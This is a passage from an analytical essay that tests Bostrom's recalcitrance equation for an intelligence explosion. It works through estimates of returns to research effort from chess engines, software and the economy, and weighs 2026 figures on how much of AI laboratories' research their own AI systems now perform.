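Effort has in fact grown quickly. Tadepalli estimates that the research staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold a year. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon grows 6.9-fold a year. If we use staff numbers to measure effort, recalcitrance falls by about two-thirds a year when we measure progress in hours, and rises 2.4-fold a year when we measure it in doublings. This calculation is crude because it ignores computing power and the quality of the researchers, but it shows the same contradiction in real data as in the invented example.

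Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in horizons and increased computing power for the rest. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's updated data, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Such a slowdown would lengthen the doubling time even if research had not become harder.

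The doubling time also varies with the tasks and the conditions. *Think Fast* (2026) measured how well models do without writing out their reasoning, and found a doubling time of 373 days, compared with 182 days for METR's tasks, where models can reason and use tools freely. Some of this difference probably comes from the broader mix of tasks in *Think Fast*.

### Whether some scales are better than others

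A defender of Bostrom could reply that the choice of scale isn't arbitrary. Physicists use Kelvin for the gas laws because the laws are simpler on that scale than on others. Measuring intelligence on a logarithmic scale might be legitimate but unhelpful, as it is for temperature.

For Bostrom's purposes, the obvious candidate for a scale is the amount of research labour that a system replaces. Tadepalli's model measures this in researcher-equivalents. A system that does the work of 200 researchers contributes twice as much effort as one that does the work of 100, so ratios have a clear meaning. On this scale, the assumption in Box 4 that the machine's effort equals its intelligence is true by definition. Recalcitrance is the number of researcher-years needed to add one researcher's worth of machine labour, so it is a length of time, as k was in Box 4. If A in the invented example counted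 researcher-equivalents, it would be correct, for predicting feedback, to say that recalcitrance had stayed constant.

This is a good answer to the charge that every scale is equally arbitrary, but it works less well when systems differ in the kind of research they can do. Tadepalli objects that counting researchers in a single unit implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of students could match him, his work has no finite value in student-equivalents. Similarly, a machine that solved problems beyond any human team would have no finite value in researcher-equivalents.

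Tadepalli therefore uses two quantities, the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does on them per unit of computing power. He still treats better work as equivalent to more work within each task, which he considers more plausible than doing so for research as a whole. Ord makes a related point that models measuring only the efficiency of AI describe a "labour explosion", in which the same computers do the work of more and more researchers, but do not specify how intelligent those researchers are.

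Economic value is another candidate, since money, like the Kelvin scale, has a true zero. But a system's value depends on its competitors. A translation program may lose most of its market value, without translating any worse, if a rival releases an equally good one for free. Value and technical performance can also grow at very different rates. According to CITP's post, computing power has improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades but has not made anyone happier by the same factor.

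Someone who wants to predict AI's effect on the economy might reasonably choose money as the scale, while someone studying feedback would choose research labour. Recalcitrance could rise on one scale and fall on the other without either person being wrong. Forecasting the length of a takeoff from research labour also requires knowing how much of it corresponds to strong superintelligence, which Bostrom defines by comparison with humanity's combined intellect rather than by a number of researchers.

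## Estimates from past research effort and progress

In many fields, people have recorded both the work that went into improving something and how much it improved. These records might show how quickly improvement gets harder, which could then be used to predict future progress. That would give critics of Bostrom's equation the independent estimate they ask for. Yudkowsky looked for such an estimate a year before *Superintelligence* came out. Later researchers produced numerical estimates, but of narrower quantities than Bostrom's.

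### Evolution, chess and computing

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006 and output doubled every two minutes.

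Fermi calculated in advance that the pile would start to sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. He could make this independent estimate because he understood neutrons and uranium atoms. Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands the design of minds well enough to do the same for AI. He hopes only to find out whether AI's equivalent of k is below 1, slightly above it or far above it.

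His clues come from several fields. In chess, the computer Deep Blue had an Elo rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. Better software therefore added about 500 points with a fifth of the computing power. But these figures measure only progress, not how much work the programmers did to achieve it.

Yudkowsky uses time as a rough measure of evolution's effort. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he sees no sign that intelligence was becoming exponentially harder to improve. This argument needs a common scale for the two steps, and there isn't one. It also doesn't separate the effects of larger brains from those of better-organised ones. When Yudkowsky announced his paper on the forum LessWrong, he suggested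 that brains grew because better wiring had made extra brain tissue more useful. If so, the growth of the brain doesn't show how much intelligence a given increase in size brings.

Computer chips provide the best of these records because both effort and progress can be measured in units. Intel's spending on research and factories grew exponentially, but the computing power of its chips doubled faster than the spending did. In science as a whole, progress seems to have grown more slowly than effort. The number of papers doubles about every 27 years, while American productivity growth fell from 0.75 percent a year before the 1970s to 0.25 percent afterwards, according to one estimate Yudkowsky cites.

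Yudkowsky concludes that these cases follow no single law. He proposes that each side in the debate write down a curve relating investment to returns, so that people can rule out those that don't fit the historical record. For example, anyone who thinks chips will become too hard for intelligent machines to improve quickly must choose a curve that also fits the exponential progress human engineers made.

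He could not quantify the difficulty curve. He writes that it is "difficult to observe directly", because the main data show only how fast engineers moved along it. He invents a critic who asks, "Who measures this difficulty of which you speak?" and answers that minds running a million times as fast as ours would surely not need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. That is a good reason to think that researchers' speed matters, but it does not measure the difficulty.

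*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an undated blog post, draws a less favourable conclusion from similar records. It cites a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues of industries with exponentially falling costs, where production doubled faster than costs halved. If production is used as a measure of effort, each halving of costs took more than one doubling of effort. Some of the savings also came from technology developed in other industries. The post calls the case for falling recalcitrance "ambiguous".

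### From recalcitrance to returns

Later researchers replace all three of Bostrom's quantities. For optimization power, they use the number of researchers, the amount of computing power, or both. For intelligence, they use computational efficiency, which doubles when a program can do the same job with half the computing. For recalcitrance, they estimate the returns to research effort, written as r.

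Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, take their equation from the economist Charles Jones, who used it for the productivity of whole economies. If A is efficiency and O is research effort, it reads

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × O^λ / A^β

The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of efficiency. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when effort increases. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is lower, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises, and θ is a constant that depends on the units.

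When λ is 1, this is Bostrom's equation with a particular recalcitrance curve, R = A^(β−1)/θ. As efficiency rises, recalcitrance falls if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1.

The returns to research effort are

r = λ/β

In steady growth, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling their efficiency also doubles the research labour. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. For example, the doubled labour eventually leads to two more doublings of efficiency when r is 2, but only half a doubling when r is ½.

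### Returns in computer chess

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which Stockfish's developers try out changes. They measured efficiency by the program's Elo rating. The developers have measured how much a faster computer raises the rating, so a gain in rating can be converted into the speed-up that would have produced it. A gain of 99 points counts as a doubling of efficiency.

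Between 2013 and 2024, the number of tests grew by 23 percent a year and efficiency by 55 percent. Dividing one by the other gives

r = 55/23 = 2.4

which is far above the critical value. But this division assumes that progress has settled into a steady relation with the growth of effort. Suppose that the developers had run the same number of tests every day for eleven years. Stockfish would probably still have improved, perhaps more slowly each year, and the division would have given infinite returns.

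The researchers therefore fitted the whole equation to 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily record of tests. They allowed for random jumps, because Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network. The best fit was λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, which gives

r = 0.392/0.476 = 0.82

with a standard error of 0.15. This is a third of the first answer and on the other side of the critical value, though not far enough below 1 to rule out accelerating growth.

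The two answers lead to different forecasts. If tests continue to grow by 23 percent a year, the simple division implies that efficiency will keep growing by 55 percent a year. An independent calculation from the fitted equation suggests that efficiency growth will slow towards 0.82 × 23, or about 19 percent a year. Anyone could check these forecasts against Stockfish's future ratings. Bostrom's equation gives no such forecast if people recalculate recalcitrance each year.

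Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests had any effect. If it had none, λ would be zero, and a result as strong as theirs would occur by chance only about 0.4 percent of the time. They also fitted the equation to the first 80 percent of the record and used it to predict the rest. The version that included tests did slightly better than the version that ignored them. They chose the 80 percent mark so that the 2020 jump would fall in the earlier part, because otherwise the comparison would have depended mainly on which version allowed for large jumps.

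This evidence is still weaker than an experiment because developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the ideas cause both the tests and the progress. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding something that affects progress only by changing effort, but the researchers could not find one. Yudkowsky had raised a similar possibility for chips, where Intel might have adjusted its research spending to keep pace with the industry's expectations.

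### Other software and the American economy

The researchers had only one overall figure for progress in each of four other kinds of software. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. The last column gives the range that has a 90 percent probability of containing r, if the equation and the measure of effort are right.

| Software | Efficiency doubled every | Estimate of r | 90 percent range |
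|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (logic puzzles), 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

One figure for progress cannot determine three unknowns, so the researchers started from broad assumptions about plausible values, which put r between 0.03 and 37.5, and used the figure to narrow that range. They warn that the results depend on those starting assumptions and that one figure cannot test the equation. In these four cases, r is not much better than a residual, because the estimates are close to the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort.

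Even the figure for progress can be rough. The highest estimate in the table, for SAT solvers, comes from a paper that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The researchers combined that remark with the traditional two-year doubling of hardware to estimate that software also doubles every two years.

The measure of effort is also hard to choose. For a chess program, one could count only the people working on the best chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a few people, which gives a lower r for the same progress. Ideas borrowed from a neighbouring field can also improve a program, but neither count includes the work behind them.

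Having more data doesn't always make it possible to estimate λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues had yearly productivity figures and estimates of the number of researchers for the American economy from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and the full equation gave 0.25. But the two series rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data were only about as informative as three for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had made no difference.

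They argue that research and productivity have both risen steadily, which is poor evidence that one causes the other, so anyone who believes research drives productivity must have other reasons for believing it. They don't think researchers are useless. The result for Stockfish was clearer because the number of tests rose and fell while the program improved.

### Estimates for AI research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, applied this kind of evidence to AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without additional chips. They also thought there might be ways around two obstacles, the months it takes to train a new system and the large amount of computing power often needed to test new algorithms.

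Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated that r is 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They started from the growth of research effort and the resulting improvements in software, then adjusted for computing bottlenecks and for AI systems becoming more intelligent as well as more efficient. Both papers rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so their agreement with those estimates does not independently confirm them.

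Their model assumes that research labour is proportional to the level of software, much as Bostrom assumes in Box 4 that a machine's effort is proportional to its intelligence. If r stays constant, each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p measures how much progress speeds up when more AI researchers work at once. Suppose p is ½ and the first doubling takes a month. An independent calculation shows how much the range for r matters:

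| r | Time for the 11th doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15 years |
| 1.2 | 17 days |
| 3.6 | 2.5 days |

Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by a fixed amount each time software becomes twice as good, reaching zero at a ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated research system. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 10 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after about five and a half doublings. Progress would accelerate until software was about 45 times better and then slow down, with most of the ten-billion-fold improvement still to come.

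They give a probability of about 60 percent that progress will at first accelerate. This figure follows almost entirely from the range they chose for r. They spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of r, and on that scale 58 percent of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1. If they had started the range at 0.2, the probability would have been 44 percent. They acknowledge that guesswork strongly influences their results and call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation".

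With these assumptions, Davidson and Houlden think it about 60 percent likely that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about 20 percent likely that they will compress more than ten years into that time. They consider this more conservative than Bostrom, who found a takeoff of days or weeks plausible. They report that Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Erdil's work on returns underlies many of the figures used here.

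Returns may be higher for hardware than for software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, report that each past doubling of all the inputs to hardware research led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. They expect this number to stay above one, although counting only intellectual work would lower it, as would approaching the physical limits of chips. They therefore think it 65 percent likely that AI systems designing better chips could sustain accelerating progress by themselves, compared with about 50 percent for software. Hardware feedback would start more slowly, because factories need many months to adopt a new technology and produce a large stock of chips.

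Davidson and colleagues also summarise the software estimates as 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort. These are the lowest and highest of the five central estimates, for chess and SAT solvers respectively. The uncertainty is wider, since the ranges for individual fields run from 0.2 to 6.9.

### How fast AI has become more efficient

All estimates of r for AI depend on how quickly algorithms have improved, and researchers disagree about this by more than a factor of ten. Davidson and Houlden say that effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, has grown about tenfold a year. They attribute half of recent progress to software, which on a logarithmic scale means that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated an annual improvement of about sixfold, with a range from 1 to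 50, and MIRI's Technical Governance Team estimated between 16-fold and 60-fold.

To see what this does to r, take Tadepalli's estimate that the research staff of leading laboratories grows 2.4-fold a year, and divide the logarithm of each growth factor for efficiency by the logarithm of 2.4. For threefold growth, this gives

r = ln 3/ln 2.4 = 1.10/0.88 = 1.25

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r |
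|---|---|
| 1-fold (no progress) | 0 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 |
| 6-fold | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | 3.2 |
| 50-fold | 4.5 |
| 60-fold | 4.7 |

These values come from the same simple division that went wrong for chess, so they are unreliable. But changing only the inputs is enough to move the estimate from no returns at all to an r far above the critical value.

Some of the disagreement may arise because there is no single thing to measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that a new algorithm can save much more computing in a large application than in a small one, and that a narrow test may become easy while a broad one hardly changes. Researchers can track how the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance on one test falls, or build a model that averages over many systems, but Erdil and colleagues find neither method completely satisfactory.

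### Separating researchers from computing power

The calculation above gives researchers credit for all the progress, but laboratories were also buying more computers for experiments. Davidson and Houlden combine the two as

research input = labour^α × compute^(1−α)

leaving out constants. The exponent α is labour's share of the work. A software explosion increases labour but not computing power, so the returns that matter are the returns to labour alone, which are α times the returns to both together.

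Suppose labour and computing power both grew 2.4-fold a year while efficiency tripled. Their combined returns are then 1.25. If labour's share is 90 percent, r is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If the share is 60 percent, r is 0.75 and progress slows. The past record would be the same in both cases because the two inputs grew at the same rate. The record could help to find α only if the inputs had grown at different rates, or if someone had changed one while holding the other constant.

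The formula also implies that adding labour can always produce more research, without limit, even if computing power and the number of experiments stay fixed. Davidson and Houlden call this "an important assumption". It corresponds to the square-root case in the earlier example of programming and experimentation, where each ability made the other more productive. If the scarcer ability limits the work instead, extra AI researchers will eventually add nothing, whatever r was when people did the research.

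### Efficiency and intelligence

The later work uses measurable quantities, such as tests per day and computing per task, whereas critics could fairly say that Bostrom gave them nothing to measure. The fitted equation for chess could have shown that effort made no difference, as the one for the American economy nearly did, and it gives a definite forecast for Stockfish. For chess, at least, one can fit r to past years and use it to predict later ones, which meets much of the demand for an independent estimate.

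Applying an estimate from one field to another is a larger extrapolation. The best estimates for chess and SAT solvers, 0.8 and 3.5, are on opposite sides of the critical value, and their ranges barely come close to each other. Even if both are accurate, they don't show which field AI research resembles more.

The equation also assumes a particular scale for progress. Erdil and colleagues choose a measure, A, that should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. They therefore convert Elo ratings, which rise roughly in a straight line, into efficiency. On the raw Elo scale, steady progress is a shrinking percentage each year, so simply dividing growth rates would give returns that fall towards zero. Efficiency is a reasonable choice for studying feedback, since a program that needs half the computing can run twice as many copies. But an r of 1.2 applies to efficiency and need not hold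 for other measures of progress.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord distinguishes a labour explosion from an intelligence explosion. His example of a labour explosion is a 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors, in which AI systems do research as well as people and become steadily cheaper to run. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, since the systems could also use their labour to make themselves more intelligent.

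Ord also doubts how useful any measured value of r is for forecasting. His blow-up condition depends on returns at every later level of ability, so high returns at one level can make up for low returns at another. A laboratory that measured an r of 1.2 over its last three doublings would have some evidence that progress will accelerate, but it would have to assume the shape of the curve to predict anything about the next ten. Measurements are also so noisy that a true value of 0.9 could easily be measured as 1.2.

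## Experiments and records from AI laboratories

The historical estimates mostly come from years when people did nearly all the research. Bostrom's forecast depends on what happens when the AI system does much of it, so that O_system becomes comparable to O_project and O_world. In 2026, AI companies published figures on how much of their research their own systems do. If these figures are reliable, researchers can now observe one term in Bostrom's equation, O_system, as it grows.

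### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI research AI itself performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the resulting R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI. At level 0, AI is not involved. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs no human involvement. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. It collaborated or led in more than 90 percent, and did not reach level 5 in any of the areas measured.

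According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to do the rating. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A steady bias towards Claude would inflate both the earlier figure of under 1 percent and the later figure of 26 percent, so the bias alone would not explain the rise.

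The bigger difficulty is that these levels are not shares of optimization power. Suppose Claude deserves credit for 80 percent of the work it leads and 30 percent of the work on which it collaborates. Counting the latter as 64 percent of the total and ignoring the rest, Claude's share of the effort is

0.26 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.40

If Claude deserves 90 percent and 50 percent instead, its share is 0.55. Leaving aside O_world, Claude would be past Bostrom's crossover in the second case but not in the first. The index provides no basis for choosing between the two sets of credits. Both also assume, as Bostrom's sum does, that the partners' efforts can be added together.

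Another measure is how much longer the work would take without Claude. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time people would need to do everything themselves. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and changed nothing else, the work would take 74 percent as long, so research would go 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also doubled the speed of the 64 percent on which it collaborates, research would go 2.4 times as fast. The 10 percent that Claude does not speed up would then take nearly a quarter of the remaining time and would limit further gains, as Amdahl's law describes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic is already limited in this way, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

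Raw counts of machine effort are easier to get. In August, about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep climb from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Bostrom's definition requires effort to be weighted by quality, and neither figure is. Spending would also rise if researchers let the agents run longer for the same results.

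### Productivity depends on what one counts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

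Readers have good reason to distrust such polls. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it was weak evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own research on how badly people answer questions of this kind. In a 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues at METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

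Those developers used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than Mythos Preview. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers put their gains at 1.4-fold to twofold. The survey is more recent but no better as evidence, since it again relies on people's own estimates.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. If activity is treated as effort and releases as improvement, recalcitrance more than doubled, because effort rose to as much as 2.8 times its old level and improvement to only 1.3 times. The same data would show no change in recalcitrance if only released code counted as useful effort, since effort would then also have risen by 30 percent. The extra code may have been waiting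 for review, or there may have been little need for it.

One of Anthropic's examples raises the same problem. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut a class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so Claude did not save anyone four years. Crediting Claude with four years of design effort would measure how long a person would have taken to make the fixes, but Bostrom's purposes require a measure of how much they helped to make the next system better.

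### Giving every model the same problem

Setting every designer the same problem, as in the earlier experiment with Ana and Ben, keeps differences in recalcitrance out of the comparison.

Anthropic repeats one such test whenever it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

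This is fairly direct evidence that the quality of Claude's design work has risen. How much it has risen depends on the scale. A 52-fold speed-up is about 17 times as large as a 3-fold one, but the two models achieved 5.7 and 1.6 doublings of speed, a ratio of 3.6. The result also cannot be converted into an equivalent number of researchers without knowing how long a person would take to reach a 52-fold speed-up, or whether any person could.

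A large gain on one component may also do little for the whole. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the time, and Claude makes one of them 52 times as fast. Training becomes only 1.96 times as fast, and further work on the same process can never make it twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues use a formula of this type to show how AI could cause a "growth spurt" that ends when the unimproved part becomes the bottleneck.

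Learning about recalcitrance from a fixed problem requires knowing how much work each successive gain took. METR tried to estimate this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work per 1 percent of speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the time went into ideas that failed, which the successful entries alone would not show.

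METR's estimate of sixteen hours per 1 percent gain in speed expresses recalcitrance in a proper unit. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, but it can be used for a rough comparison. At that rate, doubling the speed would take about 1,100 hours, whereas Anthropic's figure for a skilled researcher on its own task implies two to four hours per doubling. The gap shows how far recalcitrance can vary between two programs that sound alike, but it doesn't isolate the effect of making the easy improvements first, because the tasks are different. METR would need separate estimates for the early and late records to see whether recalcitrance rose during the speedrun.

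METR then gave six AI models the code from record 78, set in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. At what improvements cost when humans make them, that would buy a speed-up of about 4 percent. The agents made only small contributions. The easiest improvements had already been made, while Mythos Preview may have had plenty of easy ones left in Anthropic's test.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. The harvest jumps when the robot first arrives. Afterwards, people have only the high apples left, and each takes longer to pick than the average apple did before. Anyone who extrapolated from the robot's first day would overestimate its contribution.

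Research with no fixed target is harder to score. In another Anthropic experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 percent of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents took about ten times as many hours. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

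In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported a less favourable outcome after giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both results. Claude's share of the work was therefore 100 percent if measured by engineering but zero if measured by accepted findings.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when a person had gone wrong, these results can track progress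 between models but cannot show that Claude has better judgement than the staff.

### Whether the pace has changed

The evidence so far concerns the effort going into AI, and there is weaker evidence that AI is improving faster as a result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document published with the model in September 2026, finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that can be attributed to AI.

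This criterion excludes an acceleration of 1.8 times, a brief spurt, and a doubling caused by more chips and staff. Applying it also requires an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. METR found that the yearly gains of Anthropic's models had nearly doubled on the company's own version of the ECI, but this doesn't measure how much of the change came from Claude.

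In a September 2026 essay asking where the intelligence explosion is, Ramez Naam objects that AI capability has risen while its rate of improvement has not. The general ECI record fits his description, with the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. One would expect a steady rate if AI's help only just made up for rising recalcitrance.

Naam's point is a good argument against inferring an explosion from rising scores alone. It is weaker as evidence about the next few years, because the large increase in Claude's share of the work came between February and August 2026. Models take months to develop, so those released by September benefited from only part of that increase. Progress might also have slowed without AI, in which case AI made a real contribution even if the rate stayed constant.

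### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong AI's help would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no more staff or computing power. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and define it as a percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency that rises as efficiency itself rises. It occurs when

returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

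The first factor is the returns to research effort, estimated from history, and it takes the place of recalcitrance. The second is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, which is the part of Bostrom's O_system that matters for feedback. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient.

For the first factor, they take both efficiency and research inputs to be tripling each year, which gives returns of 1. For the third, they use Epoch's data on how ECI scores rise with computing power. They find that multiplying effective computing power by some factor adds about 6.5 times the natural logarithm of that factor to the score, so tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points.

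For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, which would then triple efficiency again. That is about 15 percent more effort per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to it made the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right, each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent. The 7 points gained by tripling efficiency would then multiply research effort by 1.9 instead of 3, and each round of progress would be smaller than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

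This condition does not depend on the ECI's arbitrary unit. If Epoch multiplied every score by ten, each point would raise research effort by a tenth as much, but a given gain in efficiency would add ten times as many points, so the product of the second and third factors would stay the same.

The strength of the loop, which is the product of the three factors, depends heavily on the assumed growth of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. An independent calculation gives the loop's strength for both growth rates and for several possible gains in productivity over the 16 points.

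| Gain in research productivity | Efficiency grows threefold a year | Efficiency grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop is already self-sustaining in the bottom right-hand corner. That case is probably too optimistic, because it combines the highest productivity figure with a high efficiency figure, but the conclusion that feedback is too weak clearly depends on inputs that researchers dispute.

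An average over 16 points can also obscure a recent change. For example, productivity might have risen by half over the first ten points and then from 1.5 to 4 times its starting level over the last six. With efficiency growing threefold a year, the loop's strength would be 1.06 over the last six points, compared with an average of 0.56 over all 16. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response has been increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say the least certain link is how AI's capability affects the speed of algorithmic progress.

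Another way to estimate that link is to use budgets instead of opinions. If a company spends its research money efficiently, the fraction it spends on running AI researchers equals the percentage by which total research effort rises when it runs 1 percent more of them. From older data, Cunningham and colleagues infer that an extra ECI point is equivalent to about 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers of the same ability. Even at the higher figure, a company would therefore have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold of 15 percent more effort per point. At the lower figure, the whole budget would not quite be enough.

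No laboratory publishes this share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so a share that was negligible last winter may not remain negligible. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their spending on staff, experiments and agents, and the amount of computing used to train recent models. These ordinary accounting figures would narrow the range in the table more than another staff poll would.

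### Experiments that could separate the inputs

Staff and computing power have grown together, so even complete accounts would not show what happens when AI supplies far more labour and the number of chips stays the same. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out in 2025 by studying how laboratories responded to changes in the price of labour relative to computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

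They suggest that laboratories run experiments instead, giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power. For example, four groups of similar teams could start from the same program:

| Team | Gain in efficiency per month |
|---|---|
| Standard | 5 percent |
| Twice the researchers | 6 percent |
| Twice the computing power | 7 percent |
| Twice both | 10 percent |

In these invented results, doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 1.2 and doubling the computing power multiplies it by 1.4. The formula that Davidson and Houlden use multiplies these effects, so teams with twice the researchers and twice the computing power should gain 5 × 1.2 × 1.4, or 8.4 percent. They gain 10 percent, which suggests that each input contributes more when the other is plentiful. A shortage of computing power would then limit AI labour sooner than the formula implies.

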